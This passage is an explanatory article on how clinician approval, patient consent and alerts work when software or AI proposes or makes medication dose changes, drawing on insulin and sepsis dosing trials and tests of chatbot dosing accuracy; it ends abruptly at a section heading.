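# Clinician approval and patient consent before AI-driven dose changes

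## What approval, consent and alerts mean when software adjusts a dose

Titration means changing a medicine's dose in steps until the treatment works without unacceptable side effects. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists have long made these changes, often at appointments weeks or months apart. Some software now uses a patient's measurements to propose a new dose to a clinician, while other software, such as that in automated insulin pumps, changes the dose itself. In both cases, someone must decide which changes need a clinician's approval, when the patient must consent, and who responds if an alert goes off afterwards.

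### One dose change from start to finish

Suppose a 68-year-old woman with high blood pressure takes 5 mg a day of ramipril, a common drug that relaxes the blood vessels. Her clinic uses software to monitor patients between visits.

The process starts with the patient measuring her blood pressure at home, morning and evening, for a week. The cuff sends the readings to the clinic. They average 152 over 90, above the target her doctor set. Every later step depends on these readings, which can be misleading. A cuff that is too small gives readings that are too high, and if she forgot her tablets that week, the results can look much as they would if the tablets weren't working.

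Based on the readings, the program recommends doubling the dose to 10 mg. It may follow a fixed table that doctors wrote, use a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), or combine the two. Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic constrained the language model GPT-4 to a dosing protocol for a transplant drug and tested it on 300 simulated cases in *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* (2026). A developer who wants a more realistic trial can use shadow mode, which means running the software on live data without letting its output affect care.

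Next, other software automatically checks the 10 mg dose against the maximum dose, her other medicines, her allergies and her latest blood tests. Such checks have usually relied on fixed rules, but language models can do some of this work too. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, built a test of prescription review around 14 frequent types of error. With extra training, a mid-ranking model rivalled the leading general models on the short-answer questions. If a check finds a problem, the program should escalate the case, which means passing it from software to a person, or from one person to a more senior one. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, gives three examples of when prescribing software should escalate: the patient's kidney function has recently worsened, another medicine has been added to their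 list, or they report an unexpected symptom.

The case now reaches an approval step, where a clinician must accept, edit or reject a proposed change before it takes effect. The doctor might accept 10 mg, cut it to 7.5 mg, or refuse. A refusal is one kind of override, which is any decision by a clinician to reject a recommendation or proceed against a warning. Doctors can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when their own judgement or the evidence should lead them to reject it.

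Somebody then has to ask for the patient's consent, which is her informed and voluntary agreement to a treatment or a change in it. She needs to hear what the higher dose is for and how it may affect her. The conversation can also bring out facts that no device recorded, such as that she already feels dizzy when she stands up.

The pharmacy then dispenses the new tablets and she starts taking them. Mistakes can happen here too, because she may take the new 10 mg tablet together with the old 5 mg one left in the cupboard, or the printed directions may be wrong. Stanford University (2025) described a language model called MEDIC that turns doctors' prescriptions into directions for patients more accurately than general models do. One changed word on a pharmacy label can turn a weekly dose into a daily one. Mohsen Bayati, one of MEDIC's developers, explained that training penalises general models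 very little for small errors.

Monitoring follows. She keeps measuring at home, and a blood test after a week or two shows how her kidneys and her potassium level have taken the change, since ramipril can affect both. If a result crosses a line that the clinic has drawn, the software sends an alert, a message telling a person that a patient may need attention. Four terms describe how well an alert works:

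- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem for whom the alert fires.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the problem for whom it stays silent.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.
- Response time is the time from the alert to a stated human act: opening it, judging it or treating the patient.

A lower threshold catches more patients but produces more false alarms, which lead to alert fatigue, a decline in attention to alerts caused by receiving many that are not useful. Response times also need careful reading because they can measure how long staff take to open an alert or how long they take to act on it. If a nurse opens the potassium alert within five minutes and the doctor lowers the dose the next afternoon, the clinic can truthfully report either time.

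### Why changing a dose is risky, and why waiting is too

With some drugs, the gap between too little and too much is small. Tacrolimus, the drug in the Mayo Clinic experiment, stops the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney, but too low a dose risks rejection and too high a dose can poison the kidney. Potassium, which hospitals give to patients whose blood level has fallen, leaves even less room for error. *Don't stop the heart* (2026), which tested a language model on potassium replacement, notes that small dosing errors can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. Ramipril leaves more room for error than either of these drugs.

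A new ramipril dose takes some weeks to reach its full effect. If a program raised the dose again because readings were still high three days after an increase, the first increase would not yet have taken full effect, and the patient might faint a month later. Titration rules therefore set a minimum wait between increases.

Other medicines, such as ibuprofen for a sore knee, can raise blood pressure, weaken ramipril's effect and strain the kidneys. She can buy ibuprofen without a prescription, so it may never appear in the record that the safety check uses.

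The kidneys also matter, because they clear many drugs from the blood. As they fail, the same tablet produces a higher level for longer, so a dose that suited her in spring may be too much by autumn. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) asked four chatbots whether 100 elderly hospital patients needed different doses because of their kidney function. With three of the four, the answers got worse and the potential for harm rose as kidney function fell. The chatbots dated from October 2024, so the scores are old, but the pattern is still worth checking for in any newer system because it means the patients with the least margin for error get the worst advice.

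Leaving the dose unchanged also carries risk. Doctors use the term "clinical inertia" for the failure to step up a treatment that isn't working. While the woman's blood pressure stays at 152, it continues to damage her arteries, heart and kidneys, and her risk of a stroke stays higher than necessary. A week's wait for a doctor's approval matters little to her, but titration can take several steps, and if each recommendation waits a month for a signature, she may spend half a year undertreated. In intensive care, where blood pressure can collapse in minutes, a far shorter wait does harm. Delay also hurts patients who need less of a drug. If the woman's potassium is climbing, she needs the lower dose right away. An approval step has to catch enough errors to justify these delays.

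### How far a person is involved

Clinics can involve people in software-driven dose changes in at least five ways. The table shows how each would work for the ramipril patient and gives the closest of the three "loop" labels common in writing about AI.

| Form | What happens to the dose | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each change | The doctor accepts, edits or rejects 10 mg before she takes it | In the loop |
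| Preset limits | The doctor once allows any dose from 2.5 to 10 mg, and the program moves within those bounds without asking again | On the loop |
| Later review | The program makes the change, and a clinician checks the decision after it has taken effect | On the loop, if the check comes early enough |
| Sampled review | As with later review, but the clinician checks only a fraction of decisions, usually a random one | Out of the loop for most patients |
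| None | The program makes the change and no clinician looks at it | Out of the loop |

The labels follow definitions from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). A human "in the loop" approves each action before the software takes it. A human "on the loop" supervises software that acts independently, and intervenes if needed. With humans "out of the loop", the software decides and acts without human review.

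These labels fit only loosely, mostly because they leave out timing. Doctors might call themselves "on the loop" whether they review a change the same evening, when they can still stop the second tablet, or at the end of the quarter, when they can only learn from it. Sampled review can show a clinic how often its software errs, but it does nothing for patients whose cases fall outside the sample. A doctor can also be in the loop without giving each change much thought, since clicking "accept" eighty times in a morning meets the definition, and AMIA itself warns that a human "check" is not enough.

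A closed-loop system measures the patient, computes a dose and delivers it without a person acting on each dose. The term describes only the machine, so a clinician may still have set its limits and may still review its record.

### Approval, consent and disclosure

People often confuse a clinician's approval, a patient's consent and the disclosure that AI is in use. Approval is the clinician's professional judgement that a dose suits the patient. Consent is the patient's own agreement. Disclosure means telling the patient that AI is involved, which does not by itself obtain her consent.

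Approval, consent and disclosure can each happen without the others. If the doctor approves 10 mg and the pharmacy posts the tablets with a new label, the change has approval, but the patient has not consented. If the clinic's app displayed a notice when she signed up that it "uses AI to support your care", she has had disclosure, but nobody has asked her about 10 mg. She might also discuss the higher dose with a nurse and agree to it without learning that a program calculated it. Her agreement cannot replace the doctor's approval, because she cannot tell whether her kidneys will tolerate the dose.

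The timing of consent also matters. A patient who first hears of the change when the parcel arrives has little left to decide. She could instead agree at the outset to a whole plan, say up to 10 mg over three months, much as the doctor sets limits in advance.

### How often general AI models get doses wrong

Whether these human steps are worth the delay depends partly on how often the software errs. The largest recent count comes from Doximity, an American company that makes software for doctors. In October 2026 it published a test of dosing answers from general AI models (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). According to *Doximity Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026), chief executive Jeff Tangney told investors that the study covered more than 250,000 drug-dose queries across major models. The error rate was 2.3%, and the company classed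 40% of the errors as serious or potentially lethal, or roughly nine such errors per thousand answers.

Doximity sells a competing tool, so it has reason to make its rivals look bad. The same research found that its own dose checker, DoseCheck, did better than the general models, and *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems* (Landi, 2026) describes the launch of DoseCheck as part of the company's competitive positioning. Yet academic tests, which mostly set harder questions, have found far higher error rates than this research did.

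In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave six free chatbots three cases of antibiotic dosing in kidney failure between July and September 2025. On average, the answers agreed with the research literature 63% of the time, ranging from 28% for Google Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians. When the investigators asked the same chatbot the same question three times, the highest daily dose was, in the worst instance, eleven times the lowest. In *Don't stop the heart*, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat gave appropriate answers 45% of the time on 20 potassium cases, and 65% when the researchers supplied a dosing guideline.

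Some of this "error" is disagreement among doctors. The 54 clinicians who reviewed the potassium researchers' cases agreed with the guideline's answer only about two-thirds of the time. Hambrick and colleagues likewise accept that experts often give a range where their scoring required one regimen. But an elevenfold difference is too large to be explained by expert disagreement.

Over-the-counter painkillers offer a cleaner test because the label states the limit. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, most of them small, on 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of prohibited doses. GPT-5.6-terra, the most recent OpenAI model in the test, approved 14.9%. The model with the lowest rate achieved it partly by being too cautious, since it recognised barely a fifth of the allowed doses. Giving the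 models the label's facts raised their accuracy but could make them overlook missing information, such as the time of the last dose. Supplying the rules may therefore not be enough to make such software safe.

Specialised tools also make mistakes. OpenEvidence did best in the kidney test, but UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a University of Wisconsin–Madison study in which it recommended a dangerously high drug dose. People make such mistakes too, but few of these tests measured how often. In one that did, GPT-4o and Claude 3.0 calculated children's doses faster and more accurately than experienced nurses, according to Harp's summary for the medical digest JournalFeed. Those were older models, and the task was closer to arithmetic than to judging whether a dose should change.

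Newer models have appeared since all of these academic tests, so the percentages probably overstate the errors of the best systems now on sale. GPT-5-chat's potassium answers all expressed high confidence, whether they were right or wrong. In the kidney test, none of ChatGPT's 18 answers expressed uncertainty, while all 18 of Claude's did. If a clinic's approval step had sent doctors only the answers that expressed doubt, they would have reviewed all of Claude's kidney answers and none of ChatGPT's.

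## Insulin: approving each change, approving a plan, or approving limits

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People who take it need dose changes more often than people on most other long-term medicines, because growth, illness, exercise and meals change how much they need. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. Too much causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness within hours.

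In type 1 diabetes the body makes almost no insulin, and a person who goes without insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, within a day. In type 2 diabetes the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. Basal insulin provides a steady background supply, while bolus insulin covers meals and brings down high readings. Some patients inject both kinds, and others wear a pump that delivers rapid-acting insulin through a small tube under the skin. Many also wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that reports glucose every few minutes. Trials usually measure treatment by time in range, the share of the day that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L).

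A clinician who uses software to adjust insulin can approve each recommendation, a plan that the software then carries out, or the settings within which a pump doses on its own.

### Approving every recommendation

DreaMed Advisor Pro, from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes, advises clinicians on pump settings for people with type 1 diabetes. The software collects 21 days of records from the pump and the glucose sensor or meter, including the meals the patient has logged. It then proposes changes to three main settings: the basal rate, the carbohydrate ratio (how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers) and the correction factor (how far one unit lowers glucose). The proposal goes to a clinician, who approves, rejects or changes it and sends the new settings to the patient.

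The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the product on the condition that no recommendation reaches a patient until a healthcare professional has reviewed and approved it. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also lists the software's limitations. The software uses only the pump's log, so it does not account for insulin that the patient injects with a pen or for other glucose-lowering drugs. It cannot always detect when a pump has been running in closed-loop mode, which makes its advice unsafe to accept. Much of the approver's job is to check for these gaps, which a doctor would miss by checking only whether the new numbers look reasonable.

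*Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri, Battelino and colleagues, 2020) reports ADVICE4U, a randomised trial that compared Advisor Pro with specialist doctors. The 108 participants were 10 to 21 years old and used insulin pumps. For six months, half received new settings every three weeks on the software's advice and half received them from doctors. According to Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020), the software group spent 50.2% of the time in the target glucose range and the doctors' group 51.6%. Glucose was below 54 mg/dL, a level that needs prompt treatment, for 1.3% of readings in the software group and 1.0% in the doctors' group. Both results met the trial's test of non-inferiority, which rules out a shortfall larger than a margin chosen beforehand. The doctors' group had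 two severe episodes of hypoglycaemia and one of ketoacidosis, and the software group had none, but three events are too few to show that the software was safer.

The trial provides less evidence on the approval step. Its registration, on trials.co as *Evaluation of the Dreamed Advisor Pro for Automated Insulin Pump Setting Adjustments* (2016), lists the time a physician needs to give recommendations as an outcome. Neither Healio's report nor the research group's announcement, NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020), gives that time or the share of recommendations that doctors edited. According to the announcement, 85% of the doctors who used the software wanted to keep it. The Helmsley Charitable Trust funded the work through DreaMed. Changes were three weeks apart, so waiting a day or two for approval would have made little difference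 in either group.

Even a known edit rate would be hard to interpret, because doctors often disagree about insulin. Nimri, Dassau and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting insulin doses in patients with type 1 diabetes*, gave 26 doctors the same three weeks of records from 15 patients and compared their advice hour by hour. Any two doctors agreed on whether to raise, lower or leave a setting only 41% to 46% of the time, depending on the setting. In roughly one comparison in ten, they recommended opposite changes. Colleagues at the same clinic agreed only about half the time, and seniority made no difference. Advisor Pro's advice matched the doctors' about as often as their advice matched one another's. Doctors who disagree this much would also edit many of each other's prescriptions, so a clinic that counts every edit as an error caught will overstate how many errors its approval step catches.

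Approval takes less time in hospital, where doctors see each patient every day anyway. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomised 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in China to five days of insulin dosing by software or by senior specialists. The software proposed doses for the next 24 hours, and doctors reviewed them on their morning rounds, adopting 752 of 760 recommendations. Patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% in the specialists' group, so the software was again non-inferior. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. The ten doctors who used the system scored it 4.2 out of 5 for saving time, but the paper does not report how many minutes they saved.

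Several of the same researchers had earlier built a system that learned its dosing from experience. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients, in two stages:

1. They trained a "patient model" to predict how a patient's glucose would respond to each dose.
2. They trained a "policy model" to choose doses by trying them out on the patient model and on past records. Each predicted glucose value earned a score between −1 and 1, with −1 for anything below 70 mg/dL, and the policy model learned to maximise the total over time, with later scores counting for less.

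Learning from rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. Without constraints, such a system can produce doses that no doctor would give, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from what the doctors had prescribed.

They then compared the system's doses and doctors' doses with those of an expert panel. The average difference from the panel was 1.18 units for the system, 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. Junior doctors asked to approve the system's doses would therefore have been correcting software that was more accurate than they were. They might still have caught an occasional gross error, which an average does not show.

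Three specialists reviewed 40 of the system's plans at the bedside and repeated the review at least two weeks later. They adopted 77.5% of the plans the second time, more than the first. In a final test on 16 patients, with no control group, the doctor in charge confirmed doses twice a day and adopted 90.2% of them. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L over the trial, with no severe hypoglycaemia. Wang and colleagues attribute the rising adoption to growing trust. Familiarity can also make reviewers less critical, which is known as automation bias, and the adoption rates are consistent with either explanation.

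In intensive care, the approver is often a nurse at the bedside. Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues (2017), in *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, randomised 1,550 patients in Belgium and the Netherlands. In one group, software called LOGIC-Insulin recommended the insulin dose and the time of the next blood sample, and a nurse confirmed or overruled each recommendation. In the other group, nurses chose the doses themselves. Glucose was within the hospitals' own, narrower targets for 67.0% of the time with the software and 47.1% without it. Severe hypoglycaemia affected 0.9% of patients in the software group and 1.2% in the other. Nurses in the software group took a sample every 2.3 hours instead of every 3.0, so the better control required more work, and the more frequent measurements may explain some of the improvement.

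*Glucose control in intensive care* reports that nurses in Zurich and Graz overruled similar software on only 59 of 3,285 recommendations (1.8%), and lowered the dose in 54 of those cases. Some nurses rounded a small rate down to zero, and others felt uneasy with the proposed rate. Their caution is understandable because too much insulin can kill a patient much faster than too little, but the reductions don't show that the software's recommendations were wrong.

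These randomised trials compared software plus an approver with clinicians alone. None had a group that received the software's doses without review, so the trials cannot show how much the approver contributed. Some newer systems don't record refusals, and without that record a clinic cannot learn what its approval step catches. *AI-driven personalised management platform enhances glycaemic control and remission rates* describes a diabetes platform on which doctors could accept an AI-generated plan with a single click, but the researchers did not separately track how often doctors accepted or rejected the plans.

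### Approving a plan once

People with type 2 diabetes often start insulin with one basal injection a day and raise the dose until their fasting glucose, measured before breakfast, reaches a target. The rules for adjusting the dose are simple enough to write down beforehand, so a clinician can approve them and leave each change to software.

Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, tested this at four Stanford University clinics with an assistant that ran on an Amazon smart speaker. It worked as follows:

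1. The patient's usual diabetes clinician chose a protocol on a web page, setting the starting dose, the target for fasting glucose and the rules for changing the dose.
2. Each day the patient told the speaker their fasting glucose and how much insulin they had taken, in a conversation of about two minutes.
3. The software applied the rules and told the patient the next dose. Separate instructions covered very high or low readings.
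4. The clinician could watch the data on the web page and change the protocol at any time.

The AI in this system handled the conversation. The doses came from fixed rules based on guidelines from US specialist societies, so the system could not invent a dose as a chatbot might.

The trial randomised 32 adults to the assistant or to usual care for eight weeks. Patients with the assistant had an average of 7.3 automatic dose changes, compared with 1.6 changes in usual care. The assistant group took a median of 15 days to reach a dose that met their glucose target, while fewer than half of the usual-care group reached one within the 56 days. By the end, 81% of the assistant group had their glucose under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. Clinicians stepped in for four of the 16 patients who used the assistant, three times to change protocol settings such as the target or the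 maximum dose, and once to raise the dose.

Mild hypoglycaemia occurred 11 times with the assistant and 10 times in usual care. The assistant lowered the dose after each of its 11 episodes without waiting for a clinician. No one in either group had a severe episode, but with only 16 patients using the assistant, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 17% over eight weeks. The trial also compared the assistant with care that hardly adjusted doses. Usual-care patients averaged 1.3 clinic visits, and their fasting glucose rose. The assistant's advantage might have been much smaller if the comparison group had received the same recommendations with a nurse approving each one within a day. Nayak and colleagues suggested the same approach for high blood pressure and heart failure, and the company Updoc has since built an agent for heart failure.

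Other plans put a ceiling on the dose. *Review of mobile applications for optimizing the follow-up care of patients* describes an app that Singapore General Hospital tested between 2013 and 2015 in 33 people new to insulin. They started on 10 units and entered their fasting glucose daily. Every three days, the dose changed according to the average:

| Average fasting glucose over three days | Change in dose |
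|---|---|
| Above 180 mg/dL | Up 4 units |
| 126 to 180 mg/dL | Up 2 units |
| 72 to 126 mg/dL (the target) | None |
| Below 72 mg/dL | Down 4 units |

The dose could not rise above 0.6 units per kilogram of body weight, or 42 units for someone who weighs 70 kg. The doctor therefore controlled the dose through the starting dose, the table and the maximum.

The American company Hygieia uses a specialised service in place of the patient's own doctor. Its handheld device, d-Nav, measures glucose before each injection and tells the patient how much insulin to take. The software adjusts the doses as it detects patterns in the readings. *Insulin therapy for type 2 diabetes* and *Impact of a Novel Insulin Management Service on Non-insulin Pharmaceutical Expenses* explain that Hygieia employs clinicians to train patients and supervise their progress. These clinicians alert the referring doctor if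 the disease takes an abnormal course. By mid-May 2016, 533 people in Northern Ireland had used the service, 47 of them for more than three years. Ying and colleagues cite a trial in which patients with d-Nav and professional support achieved better glucose control than those with professional support alone. In that trial the software changed doses every one to four weeks, far less often than the Stanford assistant.

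More recent trials have extended the approach to people with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin several times a day. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, from 2025, randomised 84 adults to an app that recommended new basal and mealtime doses every week or to a non-adaptive calculator. After 12 weeks, HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, had fallen by 0.40 percentage points more in the app group than in the calculator group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.75 points, so the benefit could range from trivial to substantial. The investigators recorded no severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

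A patient who injects insulin still decides whether to take each dose, whatever a clinician has approved. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review from October 2026, describes a crossover trial of ABC4D, an adaptive calculator for mealtime insulin, that analysed 33 participants. They accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's recommended doses, compared with 93.5% of an ordinary calculator's, and when they changed a dose, they cut ABC4D's by more. Time in range did not improve. The trial could not show whether patients were correcting bad advice or weakening good advice because they distrusted it. Trials of doctors' approval face the same difficulty.

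### Approving limits for an automated pump

An automated insulin pump can change its delivery every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is too often for anyone to approve each change. Instead, the clinician approves the settings, the manufacturer sets some further limits, and the software doses within those settings and limits.

Control-IQ, the software in the t:slim X2 pump from the American company Tandem, shows how such a system works. Every five minutes the sensor sends a reading to the pump. The software combines the recent readings with the insulin still active in the body and predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In the standard mode, the prediction determines what happens next:

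| Predicted glucose | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Stops basal insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 mg/dL | Reduces basal insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 mg/dL | Delivers the programmed basal rate |
| Above 160 mg/dL | Increases basal insulin |
| Above 180 mg/dL | May also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

For the correction dose, the software works out how much insulin would bring the predicted glucose down to 110 mg/dL and delivers 60% of it. Suppose a woman's correction factor is 50, so one unit lowers her glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the software predicts 210 mg/dL. Lowering her glucose by 100 mg/dL would take two units, so the pump gives 1.2 units if no earlier insulin is still active. Holding back 40% leaves room for error in the prediction. If her glucose stays high, the pump can deliver more an hour later.

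Tandem fixes the correction target at 110 mg/dL and caps each automatic correction at 6 units. The clinician and patient set the basal programme, the carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor. On Medtronic's MiniMed 780G pump, clinicians can adjust the glucose target, the carbohydrate ratio and how long the software assumes insulin stays active, according to *Use of a decision support tool and quick start onboarding tool*.

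These settings matter even though the pump adapts. In *Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology*, Messer and Breton (2023) analysed data from 20,764 users and found that people with more aggressive settings spent more time in range. Messer worked for Tandem, and the data show only an association, since people who choose stronger settings may also manage their diabetes more actively. Still, the settings determine how much insulin the pump gives for the same prediction. If the woman's clinician had entered a correction factor of 25 by mistake, the pump would have given her 2.4 units instead of 1.2, and would have repeated the error with each correction. Clinicians therefore have good reason to review pump settings more carefully than any single dose they approve, because an error in a setting affects hundreds of changes rather than one.

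Most of these pumps are "hybrid" closed loops, which means the user must still enter the carbohydrates in each meal and confirm the mealtime dose. Injected insulin takes longer to act than food takes to raise glucose, so a pump that responded only after glucose rose would always be late. The user also has to refill the pump, replace the tubing and change the sensor.

If sensor readings stop, Control-IQ returns to the programmed basal rate after about 20 minutes. The user then has basal insulin but no automatic protection against high or low glucose, and must check glucose with a finger-prick. A sensor that keeps sending wrong readings is more dangerous, because the pump gives too much insulin when the readings are too high and too little when they are too low. If the tube is blocked or dislodged, the software counts insulin as delivered when none has reached the body. Pump users have no long-acting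 insulin to fall back on, so ketoacidosis can develop within hours.

In 2024, Tandem recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 insulin pump because the app could crash and restart repeatedly. The restarts increased Bluetooth traffic with the pump, which could drain its battery until it shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The FDA gave the recall its most serious classification. By mid-April 2024, there were 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths. The app never calculated a dose, and a doctor reviewing the patient's settings could not have caught the fault. Users had to rely on the battery warning and notice it in time, perhaps at night.

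Alarms are therefore the main human check on an automated pump, and it is mostly the patient and family who respond to them. The devices sound alarms for low glucose, high glucose, lost signals, blockages, a weak battery and a nearly empty insulin reservoir. Users can adjust or silence many of these alarms, but manufacturers keep some fixed, such as the urgent low alarm at 55 mg/dL on Dexcom sensors. A low alarm set at 80 mg/dL gives more warning than one set at 70, but it also wakes people for dips that would have corrected themselves, especially since the pump is already reducing insulin. Some clinics found that about a third of patients using Medtronic's 670G, the first hybrid closed loop on the market, gave up its automatic mode within a year. Their complaints included frequent alarms and requests to recalibrate the sensor. Alert fatigue is especially harmful with these pumps because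 someone who takes off the sensor to sleep also switches off the automatic dosing.

Advisor Pro cannot help with these settings because its FDA clearance excludes people who use closed-loop pumps. The MiniMed 780G researchers have begun testing a separate tool that recommends settings for an automated pump. A clinician using that tool would be approving one program's advice about another program's limits.

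### What waiting for approval costs

Suppose a 70 kg man takes 20 units of basal insulin and turns out to need 40. His dose rises by 2 units after every three days of readings, as in the Singapore app's rule for moderately high glucose, so he reaches 40 units after ten increases, or 30 days. If a doctor then takes two days to approve each increase, he gets there after 50 days.

The table adds two other arrangements and measures the shortfall in unit-days, so a day spent 10 units below the dose he needs counts as 10.

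| Arrangement | Approvals after the start | Days to reach 40 units | Shortfall in unit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approved at the start | 0 | 30 | 330 |
| Each step waits two days | 10 | 50 | 550 |
| One approval before going above 34 units, with a two-day wait | 1 | 32 | 342 |
| One step a week, at a weekly review | 10 | 70 | 770 |

Whether the extra 20 days are worthwhile depends on how many dangerous doses the doctor stops. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is dangerous, close to the rate of serious errors that Doximity found in general AI models, and the doctor stops half of these. With ten recommendations per patient, the doctor stops one dangerous dose for every 20 patients, which means 400 patient-days of slower treatment for each dangerous dose stopped. If only one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, as seems more plausible for software that follows fixed rules, the figure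 rises to 4,000 patient-days.

For most people with type 2 diabetes, 20 more days of moderately high glucose do little lasting harm, while one severe episode of hypoglycaemia can cause a fall, a car crash or death. Approving every step therefore looks worth the delay under the first set of assumptions, but it is much harder to defend under the second, particularly if the doctors who click "accept" could have spent the time on patients in trouble.

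Real delays are often far longer than two days. Usual-care patients in the Stanford trial had 1.6 dose changes in 56 days, or one every 35 days. At that pace, ten steps would take nearly a year. Doctors who rarely see their patients tend to make larger changes, which shortens the process but makes each error more serious. In *Why Human Oversight Matters When Implementing AI in Diabetes Care*, pharmacist Marry Vuong told Klein that ideally AI would generate the advice and a licensed professional would "just double-check it" before it reached the patient. That works if someone checks promptly, but an approval step with no deadline and no one to cover absences can recreate the inertia the software was meant to prevent.

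An approver is most useful when glucose readings are misleading. The man's glucose may be high because he has been skipping injections. If the software keeps raising the dose and he then starts taking every injection, he could collapse. Or he may be on a short course of steroids, which raise glucose, and would need much less insulin once the course ends. A program can ask about both, and the Stanford assistant raised the dose only if patients had taken their insulin. It is harder to write a rule for a patient who has lost weight, is eating less or has started having trouble remembering what he injected.

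Diabetes specialists start to question further increases in basal insulin at around 0.5 units per kilogram, because high glucose at that point often comes from meals, which more basal insulin won't fix. For this man the threshold is 35 units. If his doctor lets the software raise the dose to 34 units and reviews the case before any further increase, the titration takes two extra days instead of 20, and the review happens when the treatment itself may need to change.

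Insulin dose reductions should not wait for approval. If a patient's fasting glucose falls to 65 mg/dL, the software should be able to cut the basal dose at once and notify the clinician afterwards. In type 1 diabetes, reductions should stop at a set minimum dose, because too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis.

A trial could compare these choices directly by giving every patient the same software and randomising them to have doctors approve either each dose change or the overall plan. It would have to be far larger than the Stanford trial because severe hypoglycaemia is uncommon. A clinic could learn something sooner by letting the approved plan run while doctors independently judge a random sample of its recommendations and stop any they consider dangerous. If they stopped almost none, and patients came to no more harm than under step-by-step approval, the clinic would have good reason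 to let dose changes take effect without waiting for a doctor to approve each one.

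## Whether doctors catch a wrong dose: experiments in intensive care

The insulin trials recorded how often clinicians accepted a program's advice, but nobody knew beforehand which recommendations should be rejected. To test whether doctors catch wrong doses, researchers have to show them some deliberately. Several have done so with AI advice on sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs.

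Sepsis often lowers blood pressure. Intensive care doctors raise it with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, too much fluid can cause organ failure, and too much vasopressor can lead to bleeding or a stroke. Doctors disagree about the right balance and trials have not settled it, so some researchers hoped software could learn the answer from past patients.

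### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the best-known attempt, the AI Clinician, in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, the reward-based method behind the Chinese insulin system. They trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston:

1. They cut each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 "states", or groups of patients with similar measurements.
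2. For each state, they worked out where each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses had tended to lead: to another state, to discharge or to death.
3. They set a reward for every patient who was alive after 90 days and a penalty for every patient who had died. The software then picked the combination with the best expected result in each state.

The software could choose only among doses that doctors had given fairly often. On average, it still recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors had given.

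Learning from records can produce unsafe advice, partly because doctors act on things that nobody enters in a database. Jeter and colleagues, who criticized the AI Clinician, published the chart of a patient whose doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that external factors most probably explained this. They may well be right, but a program learns only from the measurements, doses and outcome. If enough such patients survive, it may recommend leaving a dangerously low pressure alone in a patient who needs treatment.

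The AI Clinician also bases some of its advice on what happened to a small minority of patients. In 237 of its 750 patient states, 5% or fewer of past decisions matched the dose it recommends.

Past records are also a poor test of the finished software. The usual method, weighted importance sampling, scores a dosing strategy mainly on past patients whose doctors happened to do what the strategy recommends. When Jeter and colleagues used it to score a strategy of never giving either drug, that strategy usually beat the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues explain that the patients who received neither drug were the healthiest, so their survival raised the strategy's score. They deny that the same flaw inflates the AI Clinician's score, since their software recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. But they wrote that the software was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. Imperial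 College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* was less cautious. It reported that the software matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time, a figure that also comes from past records.

### Defining an unsafe dose

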